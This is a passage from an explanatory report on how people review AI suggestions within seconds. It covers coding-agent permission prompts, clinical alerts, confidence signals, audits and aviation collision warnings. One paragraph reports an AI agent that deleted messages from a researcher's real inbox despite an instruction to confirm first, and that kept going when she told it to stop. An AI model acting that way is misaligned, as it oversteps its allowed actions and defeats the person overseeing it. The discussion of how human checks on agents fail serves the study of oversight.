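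Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Evidently, people can check poorly even when they have ample time and are judging finished work against known requirements.

In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are tiny and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the gap holds up in a larger study, a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but one success may be enough to make them less careful again.

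Participants also fixed more of the hidden defects after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out, going from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Programmers who click through permission prompts seldom get such feedback, since a bad approval may do no visible damage for weeks.

### What programmers say they do

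Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

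About 77% of respondents also said they look more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when the request is unexpected. Glancing at every prompt and reading only the unusual ones would be a sensible way to handle hundreds of them. That habit should have caught a clearly dangerous command, yet most testers approved theirs. Either the testers behaved differently from working programmers, or programmers glance less carefully than they think.

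Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless, but 21% of respondents often did so when the agent wanted to read passwords or other sensitive files.

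Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also click through more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first, but this one suggests that warning people about the dangers will not be enough to make them read the prompts.

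Many people eventually stop seeing the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what someone wants, because it may come from tiredness or a deadline. A rule someone sets when tired or rushed stays in force afterward.

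Experienced users may be moving from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

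People watching an agent work can judge the direction of the work, and they appear to do this better than they judge single commands. But the agent may already have acted by the time they see a problem. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

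## Changes to the screen meant to make people check

Designers have tried to make people check suggestions more carefully by changing what the screen shows when people decide. Nearly all experiments on these changes let people take as long as they liked, and the one exception gave them a suggested limit of a minute per decision. The time a change adds is therefore the best guide to whether it would fit into a five-second decision.

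### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where the step might be a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested changes like these on AI advice with 199 people recruited online, who had no deadline. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Some people saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer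 before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no real difference, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that people rejected about 28% of right suggestions without forcing and 33% with it, while the share of wrong suggestions they rejected rose from 36% to 52%. That raises d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5, a real but small improvement in telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

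The three forcing steps did about equally well, so there is no sign that a 30-second wait works better than a click. People found the forced versions more complex, and the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard, which seems too strong. On the full task, with the AI wrong, these people went from 2% right to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be chance. But both groups improved by about as much at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for the others.

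Swaroop and colleagues used the alien puzzles to test one kind of forcing under time pressure. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation followed fewer of the bad ones (44%, against 59%), but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored hardly any better (76 out of 100, against 74). Among people who got a mixture of both kinds of help, answering first on hard puzzles raised the scores of those who tended to follow the AI from 55 to 70, but made little difference to the others' scores. A system could therefore reserve the extra step for hard cases and for people who tend to follow the AI, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be tested in a new study.

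Forcing did worse in an experiment with 48 doctors (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026; summarised in Neely, *A human in the loop is not a control*, 2026). The doctors classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

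Doctors who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so doctors had to reject its advice to be right. Those who formed their own view first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Both groups therefore caught more than half of the errors, even though most of the doctors hadn't noticed that the AI was failing. The block has no false rejection rate, because the AI gave no right answers.

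Oddly, doctors who answered first were worse at resisting an AI that was always wrong. In the last block, the researchers had also mismatched what the doctors heard and saw. This may have spoiled their first impressions, and committing early to a bad answer would not have protected them from the AI's errors. The gap could also be chance, since there were only 48 doctors and Neely gives no margin of error. Neely adds that 38% of the doctors were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do.

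Forcing has failed elsewhere too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Perhaps forcing helps mainly when people can reach a fairly good answer on their own, as they could with the meals. If so, it will help least when reviewers lack independent evidence.

A 30-second wait, or even 14 extra seconds, is too long when a person has only five seconds to act. But in jobs where people form their own view anyway, as doctors and dispatchers do, a designer could hide the AI's answer until the person makes an entry the job already requires. This would add almost no time.

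That would suit a second opinion better than an alarm. A cardiac arrest alert is most useful to a dispatcher who hasn't thought of cardiac arrest, and that dispatcher would have no reason to click a button to see it. Permission prompts have no deadline, so forcing is more practical there, but an extra 14 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day would still add up to about 47 minutes.

### Fewer warnings, sent to the right person

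Hospitals have tried to make warnings easier to take seriously. They can remove the useless ones, rank the rest by risk, offer one-click corrections, require a reason for every override, or send some alerts to a pharmacist instead of the doctor. Ranking is meant to prevent pop-ups like Citigroup's, which showed 711 messages in a single list.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on alert designs. The articles covered doctors at work rather than people in timed experiments. The review measured acceptance by how often prescribers changed an order in response to an alert. Prescribers were least likely to accept pop-ups that interrupted them. Ranking alerts, adding shortcuts and requiring prescribers to give reasons didn't appear to help. Only tailoring alerts to people's roles seemed to raise acceptance.

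This usually meant that a pharmacist received the alert, for example about a dose for a patient with weak kidneys, and contacted the doctor if necessary. Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors may accept advice more readily when a person delivers it politely, and that delegation frees the doctor's attention. A pharmacist can also judge whether an alert is relevant, which is hard to do with software.

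There is little evidence for this. Only 22 of the studies searched patients' charts for changed orders, the method Hussain and colleagues used for their comparison, and pharmacists received the alerts in only four of those. The studies also took place in different hospitals with different alerts, so the design may not explain the gap.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of checking because it can rise while people judge alerts no better. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors heeded 21 of the 376 alerts that reviewers could classify, or about 6%. If the hospital had removed 300 of the 348 useless alerts and the doctors had responded to the rest as before, they would have heeded about 14 of the remaining 76, or 19%. The acceptance rate would have roughly tripled without the doctors getting any better at telling useful alerts from useless ones. A pharmacist who passes on only the relevant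 alerts could raise the rate in the same way.

Removing those alerts would still have been a good idea because it would save reading time. If reading an alert properly takes 12 seconds longer than dismissing it, doctors would spend about half a minute of extra reading per useful alert instead of nearly three minutes. Doctors might then think careful reading was worthwhile, but finding out whether they did it would take a separate study.

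Acceptance can also rise because people obey more false alerts, as the medical students in the simulated prescribing experiment did. The acceptance rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Three studies in the review by Hussain and colleagues measured it both by clicks inside the alert and by changes to the patient's chart. For the same systems, clicks gave rates of 18%, 26% and 40%, while chart changes gave 47%, 41% and 66%.

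Few researchers have used a better measure. Only three of the 22 reviews of alerts that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether responses were appropriate. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians.

Making people give a reason for an override doesn't guarantee that they have one. In a study by Slight and colleagues that the review cites, prescribers often justified overrides by saying they would monitor the patient, but there was evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases. Typing or choosing a reason also takes several seconds, and people can learn to pick the same one every time.

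Removing or ranking alerts doesn't slow decisions, because the hospital does the work beforehand. A red box for the most dangerous alerts takes no longer to see than a grey one. But hospitals find it hard to switch alerts off, since someone may later blame them for a missed danger. Hussain and colleagues also describe the risk of disabling alerts. Before a 1997 plane crash, air traffic controllers had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

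Reducing the number of alerts may be the wrong remedy if people are misjudging one kind of danger rather than tiring of alerts in general. If doctors underrate drug interactions, for example, alerts that state more clearly how serious the interactions are may work better than a rule that triggers alerts in fewer cases, which could miss dangerous combinations. Sending an alert to a pharmacist takes none of the doctor's time, but it works only if the order can wait for the pharmacist.

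### Showing evidence without a verdict

A system can also show people evidence and leave the conclusion to them. Benk and Miller compared this with several kinds of recommendation in their word-puzzle experiment. The task had no deadline, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Some people got only a recommendation, some also got an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and some could explore other interpretations alongside it. Another group could explore the evidence but never saw a recommendation.

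Everyone, including people with no AI, was cautious about saying that a theme was present. All three kinds of recommendation made people less cautious, but those who saw only the evidence were about as cautious as they would have been on their own.

Benk and Miller measure caution with a number, c, which comes from the same two rates as d′:

c = −½ × [z(share of real themes found) + z(share of false themes accepted)]

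A higher c means that people want more evidence before saying yes. Without AI, c was about 1.16. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower with both a recommendation and an explanation. For someone with a d′ of 1 (an assumed value), the share of false themes accepted would rise from about 5% without AI to 7% with a recommendation and 9% with both. The share of real themes found would also rise, from 25% to 32% with a recommendation and 37% with both.

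So the explanations and uncertainty signs didn't prevent the shift, and may have made it larger. People who got recommendations, with or without explanations, also grew less cautious as the session went on, while those who saw only evidence did not. The evidence-only group also improved most at telling real themes from false ones, although their final skill was not clearly higher than anyone else's.

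Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on the job. If real and false themes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of c is zero, and a recommendation moves people towards it. If saying yes means accusing someone of a crime, as in the forensic example that opens the paper, the extra caution may be valuable. The experiment measured how well people found themes, so it doesn't show how often they caught wrong recommendations.

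People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. That rules out an interactive display for anyone who has five seconds, but a simpler display of evidence might fit. Live captions in the speaker's own language are one example, since they leave the translating to the interpreter. A dispatcher's screen could highlight the caller's words "he's gone blue" instead of showing "cardiac arrest likely". Dispatchers could take that in quickly, though nobody seems to have compared the two displays. They would also have no verdict to correct them when the software was right and they were wrong.

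### Telling people when to doubt the machine

A confidence score takes almost no time to read, and in principle it shows people which suggestions need a closer look. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several such signals. Its 272 participants used details such as age, education and job to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, and an AI's predictions were wrong in eight of those.

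People without AI scored 78.0% on average. Among those with AI, one group saw only its predictions, and a second was also told beforehand that the AI was 80% accurate. A third group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fourth group saw how accurate it had been for similar people. The last two columns below are estimates from the study's statistical model for a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right.

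| What people saw with the prediction | Average score | Wrong predictions refused | Right predictions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 79.0% | 27% | 7% |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 22% | 5% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | 28% | 3% |
| Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 31% | 3% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't clearly improve scores, which makes sense because knowing it is right 80% of the time doesn't help people find the other 20%. Showing its confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did help, raising d′ from about 0.9 to between 1.2 and 1.4. But even the best group got only one more case in 40 right than the AI alone, which would have scored 80%.

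The signals helped mainly by increasing how often people accepted the AI's correct predictions. The share of its errors that people caught barely changed, and the differences could be due to chance. The researchers chose cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low signal and half with a misleadingly high one. People caught more of the errors with low signals and fewer of those with high signals, so the two effects largely cancelled out. When the AI was wrong but the signal was high, showing its confidence nearly tripled the odds that people followed it, and showing its accuracy on similar cases nearly doubled them.

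*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for clinicians by several of the same researchers, presents the result more favourably. Its abstract calls accuracy on similar cases "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original figures don't support that. People were more likely to follow those wrong predictions when they saw this signal than when they didn't. They followed slightly fewer of them than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference could be chance. The signal couldn't have warned people about these predictions, because the researchers had made sure it was high whenever the confidence score was high.

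A signal helps more when it tracks the AI's errors more closely. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. They answered each one, then saw an AI's answer marked high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time. When the label matched the answer (high for right, low for wrong), people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong answers marked high confidence and reject right answers marked low confidence.

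The labels in this experiment were more extreme than real confidence scores, since an accurate label nearly told people whether the answer was right. The result therefore shows how strongly people respond to a label more than how well they check. Someone who accepts every answer labeled "high" and rejects every answer labeled "low" is following the label instead of checking, and will do well only when the labels are accurate.

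A confident AI error can mislead people who would have been right alone. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports results for 15 cases in which people judged whether a patient had cancer. In one case, 86% of people working alone correctly said that it was cancer. The AI was 94% confident that it was not, and only 46% of people who saw its advice got the case right. People also did worse with the AI's advice in the other two cases where it was wrong, but better in all 12 where it was right.

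Of these changes, a reliability signal fits most easily into five seconds. People in the income study had no deadline, but the whole session typically took about 15 minutes, so they can't have spent much more than 18 seconds on each case. An interpreter could notice much faster than that that a number on the screen is grey instead of black.

A good signal could also help people divide their time when suggestions arrive in a queue. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer has 5,000 seconds for 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and a low-confidence flag marks 100 suggestions, including 15 of the wrong ones. Spending one second on each unflagged suggestion would leave 41 seconds for each flagged one. The reviewer could then check the flagged suggestions properly, but would probably miss most of the other five errors. A dispatcher or interpreter can't save time on one suggestion to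 spend on another.

The signal is difficult to build. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict when their income model would be wrong, but it was right only 66% of the time when errors and correct predictions were equally common. Reviewers most need the signal when an AI fails in a new way, but the AI may then give no sign of uncertainty.

### Explanations people can check at a glance

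In the meal experiment, people who got explanations from the AI found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, far less often than people with no AI. Designers have hoped that explanations would help people spot an AI's mistakes, but these explained how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. Those figures concerned an ingredient the AI shouldn't have picked, so reading them carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake. To find it, people had to compare the AI's list of ingredients with the picture and notice what was missing.

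Many people probably don't read explanations closely. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Even the intensive-care doctors, who had minutes for each case, didn't clearly look more at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe.

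*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. After reviewing about 50 papers, Microsoft (2024) also reported that explanations designed to make answers easier to check help reduce overreliance on generative AI, as do first-person expressions of uncertainty and the AI's criticism of its own answer.

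By that standard, most explanations won't work in five seconds. A person reading four words a second would spend all five seconds on a 20-word explanation, leaving no time to compare it with the patient, the caller or the code. A useful explanation would have to point to one fact that the person can confirm at once. For example, a doctor can check "Penicillin allergy recorded in 2019" by asking the patient, but wouldn't have time to check a list of the 12 factors behind a sepsis score.

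Longer explanations may be useful when people have more time. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which an AI split a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made its work easier to check and correct. A programmer could use such a breakdown to check an agent's plan, since the agent will wait, but an interpreter would have to find the doubtful step while listening to the next sentence.

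## Moving the judgement out of those seconds

Most changes to the screen still leave one person a few seconds to decide. An organisation can also have someone make the judgement earlier or later, or let software make part of it.

### Before the suggestion arrives

Whoever sets a limit in advance can spend days on it. For example, a hospital pharmacist who wants to cap the dose of a drug can test a proposed cap on last year's orders and count how many it would have blocked, and how many of those were correct. Once the cap is in force, a doctor who types 100 milligrams instead of 10 can't send the order, however busy the ward is. At Citigroup, limits like this stopped $248 billion of a mistaken order after the trader had clicked past the warnings.

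The cap works only if the person placing the order can't dismiss it. Some patients need an unusual dose, so the hospital has to name somebody who can lift the cap, preferably someone with time to ask why. A cap also catches only mistakes somebody foresaw. It stops a tenfold overdose but not a normal dose of the wrong drug.

Hospitals can also move an alert to a point in the work where people are ready for it. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes how a large health system changed three pop-up alerts. The health system moved one, a reminder to screen patients for HIV, to the moment when clinicians order laboratory tests. The alert then appeared 87% less often, yet monthly screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547. Many clinicians who had dismissed the reminder were probably busy with something else rather than opposed to the test.

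The second alert, an administrative one, can no longer reappear within four hours. It interrupted people 86% less often and they complied as much as before, so about six in seven of the old interruptions had not improved compliance. The third flagged suspect measurements of children's heads, and had been appearing during video appointments. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so something else may have contributed to the rise in HIV tests. A clinician could also order the test by reflex, though a needless HIV test does little harm.

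A hospital may not have to move many alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and found that eleven of them accounted for nearly half of overrides. One warned bedside nurses that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions. Its designers had meant it for infection-control staff, and many nurses thought it was outside their job. The review team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff, who could judge it, but the paper doesn't report what happened next.

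### Buying time

Where an action can wait, the organisation can hold it until someone has had a proper look. A delay is worthwhile if

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of waiting

Suppose 0.2% of suggested trades are wrong, a reviewer with more time would catch half of those, and each one caught saves £100,000. The delay is then worth 0.002 × 0.5 × £100,000, or £100 per suggestion. If holding a trade for a minute costs less than that on average, the firm should hold it.

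The middle figure should be the *extra* chance of catching the error. If traders already catch 20% of errors on the spot and would catch 50% with more time, the delay adds 30 percentage points and is worth £60. With more time, reviewers may also refuse more correct suggestions. If they refuse another 1% of these, at a cost of £2,000 each, the value of the delay falls by about £20, to £40.

A delay is worth more when the possible loss is larger, so the firm needn't hold everything. On the same assumptions, before counting needless refusals, a delay is worth £6 when the possible loss is £10,000 and £6,000 when it is £10 million.

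It is hard to know how much a delay improves the catch rate without measuring it. A delay didn't measurably help the students who corrected live captions, though a few seconds may be enough for a broadcaster to cut an occasional obscenity. Waiting also may not make people look harder. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had to pause before answering still tended to miss rare targets.

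A reversible first step can give people more time to check a suggestion without holding up the work. Instead of deleting files, an AI agent could move them to a folder that empties after a week. The programmer then doesn't have to predict what the deletion will break, because a program that needs a missing file will fail while there is still time to restore it. This works less well for files used once a year or less.

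### Letting software pass the routine cases

An automatic check can approve the suggestions that look safe and send the rest to a person. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who has 5,000 seconds for 1,000 suggestions, spends five seconds on each and catches eight of the 20 wrong ones. Now suppose a check approves 950 suggestions and sends the reviewer the other 50, including 16 of the wrong ones. The reviewer has 100 seconds for each and catches 12 of the 16. Eight errors get through instead of 12, and the reviewer never saw four of those eight.

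Besides having more time, the reviewer benefits from seeing a higher share of wrong suggestions, now 32% instead of 2%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when 2% of images contain a target rather than 50%, people find a smaller share of the targets and decide sooner that nothing is there.

The same effect applies to anyone who handles the 950 suggestions that passed the check. Only four of those are wrong, about one in 240, and the person knows that software has already approved them. That person is likely to trust the suggestions, so the organisation can't count them as a second safeguard. Even the check in Anthropic's experiment, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, let the rest through. Someone therefore has to review a sample of what the check approves, as well as what it flags.

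### Checking a sample afterwards

Price's proposal to audit random samples of a medical AI's output suits errors that no single case reveals. The Regulatory Review gives his example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have little chance of noticing this, but an audit at each new hospital could find it. However, Price points out that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI themselves.

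The rarer the errors, the larger the sample auditors need. If a share p of the output is wrong, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a tool that is wrong once in 500 cases, auditors need about 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of including an error. At five minutes a case, that is 125 hours of work. If the error rate rises to one in 20, 60 cases are enough. A small audit can therefore show that a tool has started to fail often, but it will probably miss the occasional mistakes of one that works.

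An audit helps the person in the sampled case only if someone can still undo the action. A bank can refund a wrongly charged fee, and a broadcaster can correct captions before a repeat. An audit comes too late for a patient who has already had the wrong operation, although it may protect the next patient.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

Sampling can also test the people who do the checking, and airports have the most experience of this. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how security screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each is harmless. A system called threat image projection occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, a message shows whether the threat was planted. If so, the screener examines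 the bag again without the added image. One reason for the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, is that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little feedback.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. It analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore help to separate better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate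 how well screeners find real items, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images.

The scores also don't include a false rejection rate, because screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system didn't separate those stops from false alarms.

Scoring someone fairly takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough ranking, provided the images were hard enough. For decisions with consequences, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend a higher standard, which took 214 images on average. The airport's system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a programmer who answers 200 permission prompts a day would see 100 planted prompts in about 17 working days. The typical prescriber at Duke, who gets 12 alerts a month, would need 24 years.

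Planting errors may also improve detection. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. Adding displays with planted targets, followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear rise in false alarms. But a quarter of all displays had planted targets, far more than at the airport, so the benefit there may be much smaller.

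The improvement also depended on what the researchers planted. In another of their experiments, every planted target was the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other letter. Eye-tracking showed that students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the planted targets but didn't examine more of the display, which may explain the result. If a company plants only familiar AI errors, its reviewers may therefore get better at finding those errors but not at noticing new kinds.

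Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted. The researchers recommend adding frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting a real threat.

A planted error also has to be harmless if the reviewer accepts it. Anthropic managed this by changing only the text of the command. A false alert during a real emergency call could distract the dispatcher from the patient, so a call centre would do better to test dispatchers on recorded calls.

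### Pilots who are supposed to obey

In one well-established case, the designers wanted no check. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes the alerts at cruising height. The first sounds about 48 seconds before the closest point, and the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, the system tells the crew to climb or descend, and they are expected to respond within five seconds.

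Pilots have little time to check the instruction, and checking can make things worse. If both aircraft receive instructions, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who rejects "climb" and descends instead may fly straight towards the other aircraft, which is correctly descending.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was working at two screens about ten feet apart. The main telephone line and a visual conflict warning were out of service for maintenance. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, they received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

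The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system "says 'climb'". The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the instruction and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the two instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew compared the TCAS instruction with the controller's, as a careful reviewer normally would. But the controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew, and even misstated which side of the Tupolev the Boeing was on. The Tupolev's operations manual also put the controller's instructions first, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. Germany's accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), listed the crew's continued descent as an immediate cause and the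 incomplete, partly contradictory rules as an underlying one.

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, now tells pilots to follow the instruction promptly even if it conflicts with air traffic control. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, repeats this in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

Pilots still often fail to follow collision-avoidance (TCAS) instructions properly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict measure, pilots were following 37.9% of them correctly after eight seconds. A pilot who is climbing when told to descend may need longer than that to reach the required speed. A second measure that allows for this put correct responses at 55.0%, with another 31.4% in the right direction but too weak. For plain "climb"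 and "descend" instructions, correct responses never exceeded 33% by either measure. The radar timings are only approximate, and the study didn't look into the pilots' reasons.

*TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports on a survey of 3,800 pilots. They did not follow 15% of instructions, in 45% of those cases because they had seen the other aircraft. In the radar data, a similar share of responses, 14%, were neither correct nor merely weak. Pilots may not think of a slow response as failing to follow an instruction.

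A pilot who sees the other aircraft and judges it harmless is vetting the instruction, and probably comes to no harm nearly every time. IATA counts three mid-air collisions between 2016 and 2025, with 69 deaths. Flying against the other crew's instruction is also a danger less often than the Überlingen case suggests, since both aircraft received an instruction in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters in the radar study. In the other encounters, the reason to obey is that the system is faster and has better measurements. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed further apart when pilots followed instructions correctly, though the most serious failures were too rare for firm statistics.

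Airlines can check the responses afterwards instead. IATA has added the more lenient measure to a platform where airlines compare their pilots' responses. Manufacturers can also automate more of the manoeuvre, since there is less reason to make pilots carry out an instruction they aren't supposed to judge. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents one function for preventing alerts and another that connects TCAS to the autopilot.

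Pilots need a signal they can trust if they are to obey it. On 1 March 2025, several flights near Washington's Reagan airport received false collision alarms. Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had caused them by testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied involvement (FLYING, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*). In a letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats cited an FAA finding that the Secret Service had operated its anti-drone system outside the agreed requirements. A pilot with five seconds to respond can't investigate any of this, so other people have to protect the signal from interference.

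### Which AI systems people should obey

Obeying a machine without checking makes sense when it is right more often than a hurried person would be, and when following a wrong instruction does much less harm than ignoring a correct one. The possible instructions must also be few enough for engineers to test thoroughly beforehand. The case is stronger when people have to coordinate, because one person's veto can upset everyone else's plans. Few of the AI systems that people now check in seconds meet all these conditions.

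| System | For obeying | Against obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Number on an interpreter's screen | 96% of displayed numbers were right in one test, while interpreters' own error rates range from 21% to 70% | The audience hears any wrong number |
| Cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen | Would have added the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert | 2,122 false alerts, or about 96 for each added arrest |
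| Commercial sepsis model | Early treatment can save lives | About seven in eight alerts are false, and treatment can harm some patients |
| Command proposed by an AI agent | Most commands are harmless | The range of commands is too wide to test, and damage may be permanent |
| Automatic block on an agent's command | A false block usually costs only another attempt | Frequent false blocks would stop useful work |

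The automatic block comes closest, because a wrong block does so little harm. An instruction to stop or wait is usually safer to obey than an instruction to go ahead, although not in a cardiac arrest. An interpreter who has forgotten a number, or never heard it clearly, also does better to read it from a reliable display than to guess. The Copenhagen alert is harder to judge. Some callers with false alerts probably needed an ambulance anyway, so obeying the alert may waste fewer than 96 responses per arrest, but a city with few ambulances might still be unable to spare them.

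## Who is answerable, and whether a weak check is worth keeping

Few of the machines that people check in seconds are reliable enough to follow without checking, and people often miss their errors. An organisation that uses one has to decide whether a review that catches few errors is better than none. That depends on what else would catch the errors and who takes the blame for those that get through.

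### What a weak check is worth

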